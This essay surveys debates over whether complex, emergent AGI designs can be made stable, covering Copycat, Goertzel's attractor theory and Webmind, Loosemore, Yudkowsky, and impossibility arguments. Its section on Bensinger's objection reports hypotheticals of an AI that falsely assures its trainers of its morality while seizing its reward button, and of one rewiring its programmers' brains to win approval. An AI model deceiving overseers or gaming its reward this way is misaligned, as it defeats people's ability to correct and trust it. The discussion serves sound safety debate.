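Porter expected the guidance to come mainly from the system's own history. In a thread titled "Evidence complexity can be controlled by guiding hands", he described a machine with much the same architecture throughout, very roughly modelled on the circuits that link the brain's cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus. This uniformity was meant to leave people with fewer choices to make. Top-level goals and a reward system would control the whole machine. Most new thoughts would come from recalling similar situations, generalising from them and combining the pieces, with some randomness.

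Porter admitted that such a system would have a "tremendous number of degrees of freedom". But it would compare each new thought or action with remembered successes and failures from the most similar contexts. He described these memories as millions of guiding hands, which would tend to keep the system from "suddenly going weird on us". It could still have strange ideas fairly often, but he hoped it would judge about as well as a person when to act on them.

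Many weak guides can add up to a reliable one. Suppose a system consults 101 memories, each with a 60% chance of favouring the right action, and follows the majority. If the memories are independent, it chooses correctly about 98% of the time. But if all 101 share one misunderstanding, the system is right only 60% of the time, the same as if it had consulted one. Porter's learned patterns would come from what the system had thought, sensed and done, so a mistaken thought could become a memory and later count in favour of the same mistake. A growing system will also keep meeting situations that resemble little in its past, where it has fewer memories to consult.

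Porter thought his own approach was more stable than Novamente's because it took its patterns fairly directly from recorded experience, whereas MOSES searches a large space of programs for ones that fit. He noted that methods like MOSES had worked, particularly where people had a clear and measurable standard of fitness. He did not know what would happen if such a method controlled an AGI's high-level behaviour, where there would often be no simple standard, or if many such methods interacted. The lack of a simple standard is also a difficulty for Goertzel's self-tuning, because a tuner needs one too. Porter said it was not clear to him that learned mechanisms are always safer than designed ones.

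### Copycat

Porter's working example was Copycat, a program that the cognitive scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell developed in the 1980s. It solves analogies between strings of letters. For example, if abc changes to abd, what should iijjkk change to? Small processes called codelets do most of the work, each doing one minor job, such as noticing that two neighbouring letters are the same. The program picks the next codelet at random, but more urgent ones are more likely to be picked.

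Two other parts of the program steer the codelets. One is a network of concepts, such as "successor", "same" and "last". When codelets find an example of a concept, that concept becomes more active, and the program sends out more codelets to look for further examples. Related concepts can also stand in for each other, so the program can treat a group of letters as a single letter. The other part is a number called the temperature, which is high when the program has found little coherent structure and falls as it finds more. At a high temperature the program chooses almost at random, and at a low one it strongly prefers whatever looks best.

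In the iijjkk problem, codelets might first detect that c became d and describe the change as replacing the last letter with its successor. Applied literally, this rule gives iijjkl. Other codelets detect that the two i's are the same and group them. This makes the concept "same" more active, so more codelets search for pairs, and soon jj and kk are groups as well. The three groups follow one another in the alphabet and match a, b and c one for one, which fits better than matching c with the final k alone. The temperature drops, so the program becomes less likely to break up the groups. The rule now applies to the last group instead of the last letter, and the answer is iijjll.

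In a simplified version of the formula, the program picks each structure with a probability proportional to its score raised to some power, and the power is higher when the temperature is lower. If two possible structures score 4 and 2, the program picks the better one 59% of the time at a high temperature (a power of 0.5) and 94% of the time at a low temperature (a power of 4). The program therefore explores early on, when it has little information, and later tends to keep what it has found. No single codelet has to be right, and runs that take very different routes often reach the same answer.

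By Porter's account, Loosemore agreed that Copycat harnesses complexity relatively successfully, and that people needed to explore such systems on a much larger scale. Copycat's success did not show how a larger system would behave, because it handled only short strings and used a few dozen concepts that its designers had chosen for such problems. There are 32 ways to divide six letters into consecutive groups, but more than 500 million ways to divide thirty. A random search that easily covers the small problem would fail on the larger one unless its guidance improved as fast as the number of possibilities grew.

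Copycat did not learn from one problem to the next, so Hofstadter and Mitchell had to build in its guidance, whereas Porter wanted most of the guidance to come from experience. Copycat shows that a suitable set of concepts can steer a large number of random steps, but not that a system can acquire such a set for itself and remain stable while doing so.

The answer a system reaches most often can also differ from the one that scores best on its own measure. Mitchell tested Copycat on the problem "If abc changes to abd, what should xyz change to?" Copycat's alphabet does not wrap around, so z has no successor. The program usually answered xyd, replacing the last letter with d. Less often, it treated xyz as the mirror image of abc and replaced the first letter with the one before it, giving wyz. Copycat's final temperature, which is lower for more coherent answers, tended to be lower for wyz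 than for xyd.

Porter expected that builders who went ahead without fully understanding the brain would have to revise their software significantly, as is usual with a new kind of complex system. He wanted them to start on ordinary PCs and, he hoped, on machines costing between $10,000 and $100,000. He didn't want to wait, partly because he thought any group with a few hundred million dollars, including groups with much worse intentions, could build a powerful AGI within a decade.

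### Existence, width and desirability

Attractors seem to offer more than guidance, because a system that returns to the same behaviour from many starting points doesn't need a correction for each mistake. But someone who relies on an attractor has to show that it exists, that its basin (the set of starting points that lead to it) is large enough, and that the behaviour there is what the builders want. An attractor with a large basin is called wide.

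Proving that an attractor exists doesn't show how wide its basin is, meaning the range of starting points that lead to it. For example, a rule might repeatedly square a number. Starting at 0.9, it gives 0.81, then about 0.66 and 0.43, and continues toward zero. Starting at 1.1, it gives 1.21, then about 1.46 and 2.14, and grows without limit. Zero is an attractor, but only for starting numbers between −1 and 1. That basin is 1% of the range from −100 to 100, and half of the range from −2 to 2. But if a system has ten such numbers, each starting between −2 and 2, and all of them have to approach zero, only one starting point in 1,024 works, by the same multiplication that can make a workable region tiny.

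### Goertzel's network of attractors

Ten years before the dispute, Goertzel (1997) had built a theory of the mind on attractors in *From Complexity to Creativity*. He treated thoughts, feelings, perceptions and actions as attractors, and the overall structure of a mind as a larger attractor that emerges from them. He acknowledged that the book mixed finished research with promising beginnings and "raw philosophical speculations".

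The theory starts with a population of entities that act on one another. Goertzel (1997), in *The Psynet Model*, called them magicians because they can create new magicians and some can destroy others. Some sets of magicians avoid the chaos one would expect by continually re-creating their own members. In his example, a and b combine to produce c, b and c produce a, and a and c produce b. Each member soon perishes, but the others quickly replace it. Some of these sets fall apart when outside magicians interfere, and he identified thoughts, feelings and beliefs with the sets that survive. In a working mind, he claimed, the surviving sets organise themselves into a "dual network", which combines a hierarchy, in which higher processes govern lower ones, with a web of associations between related items.

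In the main text, Goertzel wrote that one can argue convincingly that the dual network is an attractor. He sketched a proof, arguing that if a set of processes are all attractors, combining them with a layer of processes that recognise patterns among them still gives an attractor. In the appendix, he was more cautious. He presented the claim that a large dual network keeps producing itself only as a hypothesis, and said the model would have to be abandoned if it proved false. He also offered a stronger hypothesis, that the dual network is "wide-basined", meaning that a system started in an arbitrary condition is reasonably likely to organise itself into a dual network.

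Goertzel wrote that if the network could sustain itself but its basin was narrow, its evolution would have needed a very special starting point, and AI builders would have to choose theirs carefully. This closely resembles the needle objection, except that the small target is a starting condition instead of a combination of settings. He also wrote that nobody had ruled out other attractors, so a system that was bound to settle somewhere might still settle into something other than a dual network.

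He also did not treat stability as a sign of quality, observing that many irrational systems of belief last mainly because their parts keep regenerating one another, not because they serve the person's goals. In the same book he suggested that dreams help weaken thought-systems that have become too dominant. His theory therefore implies that an AGI could settle firmly into a bad pattern and would need a way out. He described the network as a balance between a force that creates new forms and one that preserves existing ones. The mind becomes unstable if the first is too strong and stops responding if the second is. Waser gave a very similar warning about flexibility and structure.

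Goertzel described a range of options for AI. At one end, builders could connect the processes arbitrarily and rely on attraction to produce the dual network. At the other, they could install the network as a data structure from the start, with a "governor" at each node that increases random changes when the processes there fail to meet the expectations set by higher processes. He said there was not yet any way to tell where on this range the most interesting results lay. The installed version combines constraints of the kind Waser wanted with an early form of self-tuning. It also depends much less on a wide basin of attraction, because the builders start the system inside the basin, though they still have to know where the basin is.

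The theory made few predictions that could have counted against it. A research group in Japan planned to grow an artificial brain for a robot kitten with about 1,000 behaviours, and hoped to finish by 2002. The model suggested the kitten would be reasonably intelligent only if its brain had a dual network. But Goertzel added that an intelligent kitten without one would not disprove the model, because a kitten's brain is so much simpler than a human one.

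### Loosemore's weak constraints

Loosemore later made his own stability argument, about an AGI's goals, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He attacked a group of doomsday scenarios, including one in which an AGI programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He thought such stories depend on a design he called "Canonical Logical AI", which reasons with explicit statements, attaches degrees of truth to them, and picks actions by calculating a score called expected utility.

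Loosemore's alternative was "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements, often with no clear meaning of their own, change their states in parallel to satisfy weak constraints between them. A weak constraint is a preference that others can override. The system would form its motives by the same process as its thoughts, so its values would reflect a great deal of context, and no single badly written goal could ruin them. Loosemore said that such systems are flexible, insensitive to noise and much less brittle than logical ones.

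Suppose that 1,000 equally weak constraints bear on a plan, with 600 against it and 400 in favour. If random damage reverses 100 of them, about 60 of those will have been against the plan and 40 in favour. The balance becomes 580 to 420, and the system still rejects the plan. With a single explicit goal, one fault in the wrong place could have reversed the decision. Loosemore had made the same point earlier, in *Safety of human-like motivation systems*. He thought that a cosmic ray hitting an AGI's motivation module was about as likely to give it new, violent motives as one hitting a person was to give them a working third arm.

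However, this protection works only against random errors. If the errors all favor the plan, reversing 101 of the 600 constraints against it is enough to approve it, by 501 to 499. Errors could easily line up this way if the system had learned its constraints from the same misleading experience. Porter's guiding hands have the same weakness.

As evidence, Loosemore said that nobody had built a logical AGI, whereas about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences existed, namely people. But in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the essay, he acknowledged that nobody had built a swarm relaxation AGI either, although parts of one, such as neural networks, existed. The comparison therefore favours his design only if human minds work that way and an artificial version would be as stable. In 2006 he had written that connecting many adaptive elements usually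 produces chaos, which means that most swarms would not be stable.

Loosemore proposed to keep the stability of the human motivation system but leave out certain modules, chiefly selfishness and aggression. His own concept-builder story, in which a mind fails without its apparently pointless mechanisms, is a reason to be careful about this. If human motivation depends on a balance among competing drives, removing two of them might upset it, and someone would have to run experiments to find out.

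The 2014 paper is also in some tension with his 2007 reply to Goertzel. In the reply, he asked how a system built on truth values could redesign itself without them. In 2014 he predicted that a logical AGI would do almost exactly that. It would know that its reasoning was fallible, see that its design treated its conclusions as beyond question, and rebuild itself as a swarm relaxation system. The two positions are compatible if the 2014 machine is already intelligent enough to understand its own faults, while the 2007 one is still being tuned in the hope of making it intelligent. But in that case he has accepted that a system can in principle get out of a bad design, and the remaining question is how capable it has to be first.

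### Bensinger's objection

Rob Bensinger thought Loosemore was confusing what a machine understands with what it tries to do. In *The genie knows but doesn't care*, he agreed that a superintelligent machine should be able to work out what its makers meant, perhaps better than they could, but not that it would therefore have their values as its goals. How it uses that understanding depends on the goals it already has, which the builders have to provide before the machine is clever enough to help. He argued that if they find code that makes it care about their true intentions, they will have solved the problem of making it friendly, so nobody can cite such code as proof that the problem did not need solving.

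A commenter on the essay illustrated the distinction with a program meant to hit a tennis ball. The program calculates the ball's path perfectly, then moves the racket out of the way every time because someone inserted a wrong instruction. More accurate physics would only help it avoid the ball. Another comment described a machine whose final goal is to produce whatever a present-day autocorrect program would produce. It would never improve on that program's silly corrections, because under its goal they are not mistakes. Its motivation would be perfectly stable, which would make the machine harder to correct.

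Loosemore had an answer to part of this. In swarm relaxation, motives and thoughts come from the same kind of process, so the machine has no separate goal statement to follow literally against everything else it knows. This removes one way of getting the goal wrong. But a person also uses one brain for understanding and wanting, and a swindler can understand a victim's wishes very well without sharing them. Loosemore still had to show that the weak constraints would settle on concern for people, not just that they would settle.

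Loosemore also thought that a machine could check its plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky had suggested that such a machine might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why it wouldn't first check whether they wanted this. In the longer essay he added that the scenario works only if efficiency outranks every other goal, and that a designer could easily avoid this. One reader of Loosemore's essay replied that the scenarios were only illustrations. The reader argued that designers can probably guard against any particular failure, but that there will be many and designers can't expect to think of them all in advance. The reader also recognised that Loosemore was making a more general claim, that certain features tend to make an AI careful and benevolent.

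Some of these failures would appear only as the system grew. A comment on *The genie knows but doesn't care* describes an AI that learns from a reward button its trainers press when it behaves morally. The method works as long as the machine cannot outwit them. Later it has a reason to assure them that the training has made it moral, and in the end it turns everything it can reach into reward-button circuitry. The machine's goal never changes as it gains new ways of reaching it, so someone who tested whether its motivation had stayed stable would find nothing wrong.

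## Two stronger conclusions: it should not be built, or it cannot be built

Loosemore treated unpredictability as a reason to build AGI by a different method. Yudkowsky concluded, more strictly, that designers must understand why a system will work and should not build one whose goals they cannot predict. Some later writers have argued that nobody can build an AGI, either because nobody can model the brain mathematically or because no method can find a human-like program in a feasible time.

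### Yudkowsky's demand for understanding

In 2007 Yudkowsky wrote two short essays criticizing words that people often used in this dispute. In *The Futility of Emergence* he pointed out that almost everything arises from smaller parts, so calling intelligence "emergent" neither explains it nor predicts anything about it. Calling it "magical" would tell the reader just as much. In *Say Not "Complexity"* he recalled a colleague saying that an AI would need complexity to do certain things. They later agreed to say "magic" whenever they reached a step they did not understand, so that they would not mistake the gap for an explanation.

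This criticism applies to anyone who expects intelligence to appear once a system is complicated enough. It is weaker against Loosemore, who used "complexity" to predict that designers would fail to derive a system's behaviour, rather than to explain how intelligence works. He and Yudkowsky could agree that the word marks a gap in understanding, but Loosemore thought that builders would probably never close it, which Yudkowsky thought they had to do before building an AGI.

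In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky gave his reasons for wanting Novamente closed. He expected an advanced AI to improve itself repeatedly, and he wanted every improvement to preserve its goals exactly. Evolutionary programming, which includes Novamente's MOSES, produces code that usually does what its makers ask in the conditions they test but may also do something else. He therefore judged it unsuitable for this purpose, however powerful it became. He also complained that users of neural networks can't see how the networks reach their decisions.

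He would not accept just a high probability of success at each rewrite, because small risks add up over many rewrites, just as small errors do over a long chain of inferences. A proof that covered every rewrite would remove that risk. This argument assumes that nothing repairs a damaged goal, but Loosemore later expected his weak constraints to do so.

### The quarrel on SL4

The two men had already argued about guarantees in August 2006, on the SL4 mailing list. Yudkowsky was defending Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and picks the action with the best expected result. He bet that if Loosemore named three subtleties of real intelligence, he could describe how AIXI, given infinite computing power, would handle them. AIXI is an idealized mathematical agent that considers every computable explanation of its experience and gives simpler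 ones more weight.

Loosemore replied that the astronomers who followed Ptolemy could have made the same offer. They described the planets' motions with epicycles, circles whose centres move along other circles, and could always add more circles to match a new observation, but the planets did not move that way. The comparison is apt because enough circles can approximate almost any repeating path, so a good fit is poor evidence about the mechanism. But the ideal can still be useful as a standard. Engineers can measure their designs against the theoretical limit on the efficiency of heat engines, even though the limit doesn't tell them how to build one.

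Assuming infinite computing power also leaves out the part of the problem that Loosemore cared about. There are about 10³⁰ programs that are 100 binary digits long, and a machine that checked a billion billion of them per second would take about 40,000 years to finish. A real system has to take shortcuts, acquire its own concepts and connect them to the world. Loosemore expected the complexity to arise from these processes, so he was not persuaded by arguments that the Bayesian core was free of it.

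He thought that a fully Bayesian AGI would be unlike anything complex-systems researchers had seen, because it would reason in the same way in its parts and as a whole. But those researchers tend to choose to study systems whose overall behaviour is surprising. A ledger is a simple counterexample from outside their field. If every transaction adds to one account exactly what it takes from another, the total stays the same however many transactions there are. Programmers prove facts about large programs similarly, by finding a property that every step preserves. Yudkowsky needed such a property for an AI's goals but had not yet found one.

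Loosemore concluded that looking for an absolute guarantee of a friendly AI was a waste of time. Anyone who demands a proof assumes that intelligence is the kind of system that allows one, and he believed all the indications were against this. He added that other indications of friendliness were "a different matter".

Testing is one source of such indications. If a system passes 300 independent trials, its builders can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, since a system with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million trials, they need about three million trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble the situations the system will meet later, and a growing system keeps meeting new ones. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, these limits of testing are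 a good argument for Yudkowsky's rule.

But if Loosemore was right that no working AGI allows a proof, a builder who follows the rule and insists on a proof will never build an AGI. Yudkowsky could accept that outcome as safer, but that would be a judgement about risk, and Loosemore could reasonably ask how much risk justifies giving up the whole project. The rule also wouldn't restrain builders who ignore it.

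### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Loosemore told the SL4 list emphatically that he was not saying nobody could build an AGI. Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith hold a similar view of complex systems and do say this. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, deny that anyone will ever engineer a machine with even the general cognitive ability of a crow. Their argument, slightly simplified, has seven steps:

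- A1. An AGI requires technology at least about as intelligent as people.
- A2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
- B1. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
- B2. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- B3. The human neurocognitive system is complex.
- B4. So nobody can emulate it in software.
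- C. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that mathematics alone rules out AGI, as it rules out a program that could determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. This is a stronger claim than saying that AGI is beyond current technology or would break a law of physics. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They believe that getting around the obstacle would take a greater discovery than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that such an advance will never be possible.

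The second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) keeps the core argument and extends it to large language models, the programs behind current chatbots. It also adds a chapter on the limits of physics.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, replied in detail to the first edition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguished two meanings of "cannot" in B2. It may mean that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems, or that no method could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, but they often write that no "existing" or "known" mathematics will do, which supports only the first. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can determine whether a program will stop. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof for complex systems, and Rapaport objected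 that the opinion of two great physicists cannot replace one.

He also noticed that B2 is true almost by definition, because Landgrebe and Smith describe complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough to make reliable technological predictions. Their argument then depends on B3, and they would have to show that the abilities an AGI needs, not just the brain as a whole, are complex in this strict sense. The textbook on complex systems they rely on even rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible and calls them algorithmic.

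Rapaport's objection to A2 depends on the difference between simulating and emulating a system. In his usage, a program simulates a person's ability if it produces the same results by any method, and emulates it if it also works the same way internally. He argued that an AGI needs only to simulate human abilities, and only well enough to fall within the range of human performance. A perfect emulation would have to copy a particular person, because there is no generic brain.

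Landgrebe and Smith reject approximations because, they argue, an approximate model of a complex system will diverge exponentially from the real one. If an error starts at one part in a thousand and doubles every second, after ten seconds it is about as large as the quantity itself. Measuring a thousand times more precisely delays this by only another ten seconds. Such errors rule out predicting exactly what a particular person will do. They also keep weather models from predicting the weather on a particular day a month ahead, but the models still produce storms and seasons much like real ones. An AGI would have to think competently, which is a much looser requirement than reproducing a particular person's thoughts.

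### Whether builders need a mathematical model

Landgrebe and Smith disagree with Loosemore over premise B1. Loosemore agreed that designers probably could not derive an intelligent system's behaviour, but he thought they could discover by experiment which mechanisms work.

The history of engineering supports his view. Rapaport pointed out that Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of systems that nobody can fully analyse include steam engines and computers, which people build all the time. He also quoted the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said that people can fly even though they still don't understand feathers.

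A programmer has to give a computer precise instructions, but these can describe the parts of a system, or a procedure for learning, and leave the behaviour of the whole unknown. Conway specified every rule of the Game of Life without a formula for the patterns that would appear. B1 also requires a model that predicts the behaviour of the whole. Someone needs such a model to guarantee the system's goals in advance, but not to run the system and see what it does. Unpredictability is therefore a much more serious problem for Yudkowsky than for an engineer who just wants the machine to work.

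In discussing self-driving cars, Landgrebe and Smith asked for the kind of reliability that mathematical proof can provide. Rapaport answered that human drivers don't have it either, and that what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total. He added that every model leaves things out, and that people act on incomplete knowledge all the time. A complete model might even be a handicap, because a mind that attended to everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

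One of Landgrebe and Smith's claims could be tested before anyone built an AGI. In the first edition, they held that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network whose replies would suit any conversation as a whole. A year later, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably gave such replies already, though he denied that it understood them. Chatbots have improved a great deal since, and the claim now looks wrong for written conversation. Landgrebe and Smith reached it by the same reasoning as their larger conclusion, so the apparent error should reduce confidence in that conclusion too.

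Without B1 the impossibility argument fails, but the needle objection still stands.

### A theorem about finding a human-like program

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, make the most formal version of that objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They grant that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a program for it exists, but claim to prove that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

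They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who collects examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. Her data contain no errors, she can sample as many examples as she likes, and she may use any present or future learning method. A situation is a string of n binary digits, so n measures how complicated situations can be. For each situation, some set of behaviours B_s, out of all possible behaviours B, counts as human-like. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

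Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly chosen situation. The fraction on the right is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. For example, if ten of 1,000 possible behaviours are appropriate, random choice succeeds 1% of the time and the program must do somewhat better. The margin may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia's method may also sometimes fail to find a suitable program, and its chance of success may shrink in the same gradual way.

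According to the theorem, this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, which a computer performing a billion steps per second would finish in about a thousandth of a second. The same computer would need about 40 trillion years for a method that takes 2ⁿ steps.

The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a collection of strings of n binary digits, each labeled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a small, efficient program labels every string correctly or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to determine which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, under the usual assumption that a large family of notoriously hard problems has no fast solution.

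Suppose a fast method did exist for Dr. Ingenia's problem. Anyone could then apply it to Perfect-vs-Chance by treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, running the method many times, testing each resulting program on fresh examples, and keeping the best one. At least one run would very probably produce a program that beats guessing if a perfect program exists, and no run could if none exists. For example, if one run in ten succeeds and reaches 51% accuracy, 50 runs will include a success 99.5% of the time, and 100,000 fresh examples are plenty to tell 51% from 50%. The best score would therefore settle Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara proved that nothing can settle it quickly, so no fast method exists for Dr. Ingenia's problem either.

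Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make the pieces and fit them together would be a fast way to make the whole. They also expect real engineers to do worse than Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data.

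### Guerzhoy's objection

In the proof, the data can come from any source that a fast process could imitate, whereas Dr. Ingenia's data come from people. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) thought that the whole argument fails because of this difference, and observed that van Rooij and colleagues use the same symbol for both kinds of data. They prove that no method learns quickly from every source, which computer scientists already knew in broad terms, but they don't prove that human behaviour is one of the sources that are hard to learn from.

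He showed the problem by applying the proof to other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics depends on the examples being human behaviour, so the same proof would also lead to the conclusion that no program can feasibly learn to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, even though programs learned to do this years ago. It would even apply to judging whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

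Because the theorem's standard is so low, the trouble is also easy to see in human behaviour. Suppose the situations are typed questions and the possible behaviours are all eleven-character strings of letters and spaces. There are more than five million billion of these strings, and nearly all are gibberish. Even if a million of them were sensible answers to a given question, a random choice would succeed less than once in five billion tries. A program that always replies "i dont know" would do vastly better, because people sometimes give that answer to a large share of questions. It would meet the standard without resembling a human mind. Van Rooij and colleagues say that the AIs built in practice fail to meet this standard, which cannot be right for data like these.

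Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can use. For example, people's chess moves have to follow the rules of chess. Data from a cryptographic hash function are at the other extreme, because the function is designed to scramble its input so that nobody can work back from the output. The theorem covers such data because a fast process can generate them, but nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything similar.

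Van Rooij had stressed that the theorem covers only sources that a fast process can sample. Guerzhoy replied that this restriction still allows data that no human would produce. Members of the group have since repeated their conclusion without addressing his objection.

Their own paper might offer a better answer. It notes that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, so human behaviour might include the results of computations that no program can learn to predict. Guerzhoy considered this and doubted that people carry out arbitrary procedures. When people do use pen and paper, the data could include their written steps, which would make the procedure easier to learn. Without these steps, the task can become impossible for an uninteresting reason. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but a machine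 does not need this ability to be as intelligent as a person.

His objection also undermines the claim that real engineers face a harder problem than Dr. Ingenia. Van Rooij and colleagues made her task easier by giving her perfect data, but they also made it harder by requiring a method that works for any source of data. They did not rule out that learning from people is easier than learning from an arbitrary source.

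### Worst cases and the case at hand

A worst-case result concerns the hardest examples of a problem, which an engineer may never meet. Guerzhoy compared this to a famous puzzle in which each statement in a list must be made true or false so that a set of conditions holds, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". No known method solves every such puzzle quickly. But if each condition mentions at most two statements, a fast method solves them all, even with millions of conditions. So the difficulty of the general puzzle doesn't show that a particular one is hard.

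The theorem does rule out one optimistic argument, that a good enough learning method must succeed on any data given enough examples and a realistic amount of computing time. Van Rooij and colleagues were arguing against the claim that AGI is inevitable, and Guerzhoy agreed that nobody has proved it inevitable. He also did not claim to have shown that learning from human behaviour is feasible. Proving that it is infeasible would first require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

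An engineer needs a learning method whose built-in assumptions, called its inductive bias, suit the data. No method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, but one can be far better on a particular problem. Convolutional neural networks, for example, learn so well from photographs in large part because they apply the same pattern detectors all over a picture. Guerzhoy allowed that people may never discover an equally suitable bias for general intelligence, but said that nobody has shown that finding one is mathematically impossible.

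Children are evidence that a suitable one exists. Within a few years, they learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples and some correction. But they start with a human brain, which evolution had already shaped for this kind of learning, while Dr. Ingenia has to find her own starting point.

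## What happened to systems built from many interacting parts

More than six years before the dispute, Goertzel had built a system of the kind that worried Waser and Loosemore, the Webmind AI Engine, and had found it very hard to tune. He and five co-founders had set out to build and sell the engine through a New York start-up, Webmind Inc., which closed on 2 April 2001. A week later, in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) described what his team had built and where the work had stalled. This is the main account of the engine. Goertzel was looking for money to continue the work when he wrote it, but he was frank about the engine's problems.

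### Webmind, 1994 to 2001

The Webmind engine grew out of Goertzel's theory of the mind as a population of interacting agents. His first attempt to build such a system, a small prototype in 1994, mostly made the computer run out of memory. *Digital Intuition*, a manuscript on the Webmind design by Goertzel, Wang and colleagues, reports that the prototype showed no interesting behaviour, partly because it could hold only a small network. They concluded that intelligence would need a much larger and more varied network. That was a reasonable guess, but the failure of a small system can always be blamed on its size, and the prototype gave them no way to check whether size was the problem.

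The version that Goertzel started in 1997 found correlations between trends in the news and movements in the financial markets. Experiments with it convinced the team that a small collection of agents would not be enough, and in 1998 they divided the engine into modules for reasoning, language, categorisation, evolutionary learning, numerical data, and feelings and motivation. Goertzel's earlier theory had left open how much structure builders should install, and his work on Webmind moved him towards installing it. He and his colleagues still thought a self-organising network could work in principle, but they no longer thought this was a sufficient basis for building a thinking machine.

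Additions to the engine kept creating work elsewhere. By the middle of 1999 the modules had outgrown the core that connected them, and the company's engineers in Brazil had to rewrite it from scratch. Language then became the hardest problem. The team first tried to have the engine learn language from patterns in texts, which worked badly, and then gave it rules from linguists' databases. Finally they planned to teach a "Baby Webmind" to connect words with its own experience, so that it might understand moving house by analogy with moving files between directories. The company closed before they got this working. Large language models have since learned language from text, using different methods and vastly more data and computing power, so Webmind's early trouble was poor evidence about whether the general idea could work on a larger scale.

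Goertzel thought more than once that the team was almost finished. In 2000 he became confident that the design was final, because he and his colleagues could go through any psychology or cognitive science textbook and explain how the engine accounted for each aspect of the mind. But this check only matches mechanisms to abilities. It can't detect problems that arise when the mechanisms run together, which the team encountered next.

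### Hundreds of parameters and a slow machine

At the start of 2001 the team completed version 0.5, the first to include all the modules. It had millions of nodes, billions of links and dozens of types of process. Goertzel reported that the modules worked together sensibly. One of the two problems he reported was that the engine was very difficult to tune, because it had hundreds of parameters that interacted in complex ways. Some controlled how speculative its inferences were, and others controlled what kinds of associations it made. Simulated evolution had half a dozen parameters, and the traffic between machines needed still more.

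The engine was also hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously. This made the tuning problem worse, because the team could not run all the experiments it needed to find good values.

Suppose there were 300 parameters and each trial took a day. Trying two new values of every parameter, one parameter at a time, would take 600 days, or six days on an engine a hundred times faster. But if the best value of each parameter depends on the others, the team also has to test combinations. There are 44,850 pairs, and trying just four combinations of values for each pair would take almost five years even on the faster engine. Experimenters could shorten this by testing many pairs in the same trial, and most pairs might not matter. So greater speed could have made tuning feasible if few of the parameters depended on one another, but Goertzel did not say how many did.

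As a remedy, one of the Brazilian engineers had just rewritten the most critical parts of the engine's thinking code in about 5,000 lines of C. The existing system had more than 750,000 lines of Java, although most of them handled necessary tasks such as communication between machines. Goertzel and colleagues expected the redesign to take three to six months, make the engine several orders of magnitude faster, and make the parameter problem much less severe. In March 2001 Goertzel estimated that the engine would hold highly intelligent conversations in English within one to three years, and that a second version would be able to improve its own source code one to three years after that. Within weeks the company was filing for bankruptcy, and several dozen of its developers kept working without pay.

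The company once employed 130 people and came close to bankruptcy several times before the engine was complete. The team never had the chance to search properly for settings that worked, so nobody knows whether any existed. The design may still have been one reason the money was not enough, because a system whose parameters all depend on one another is expensive to tune. Webmind therefore supports Waser's practical worry, that flexibility makes such systems hard to tune, more than it supports Loosemore's claim that tuning would never have been enough.

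In 1998 the founders had assumed that the company's commercial products would use the engine directly. They then found that a simpler system, built around a few of the engine's key processes, could predict markets from the news. They could also classify texts reasonably well with techniques that were simpler and easier to tune. For both tasks, the full engine was more trouble than it was worth. Ten years later Goertzel proposed a general reason why this might happen.

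### From Novamente to Hyperon

By 2004 Goertzel counted Webmind's complexity among its mistakes. He intended Novamente to be the simplest design from which all the phenomena of mind would emerge. A simpler design has fewer settings to get right, which helps answer the needle objection. But as Loosemore's concept-builder story illustrates, an engineer who simplifies a design may remove something it needs. Webmind had never worked as a mind, so Goertzel could not remove its parts one by one to see which mattered.

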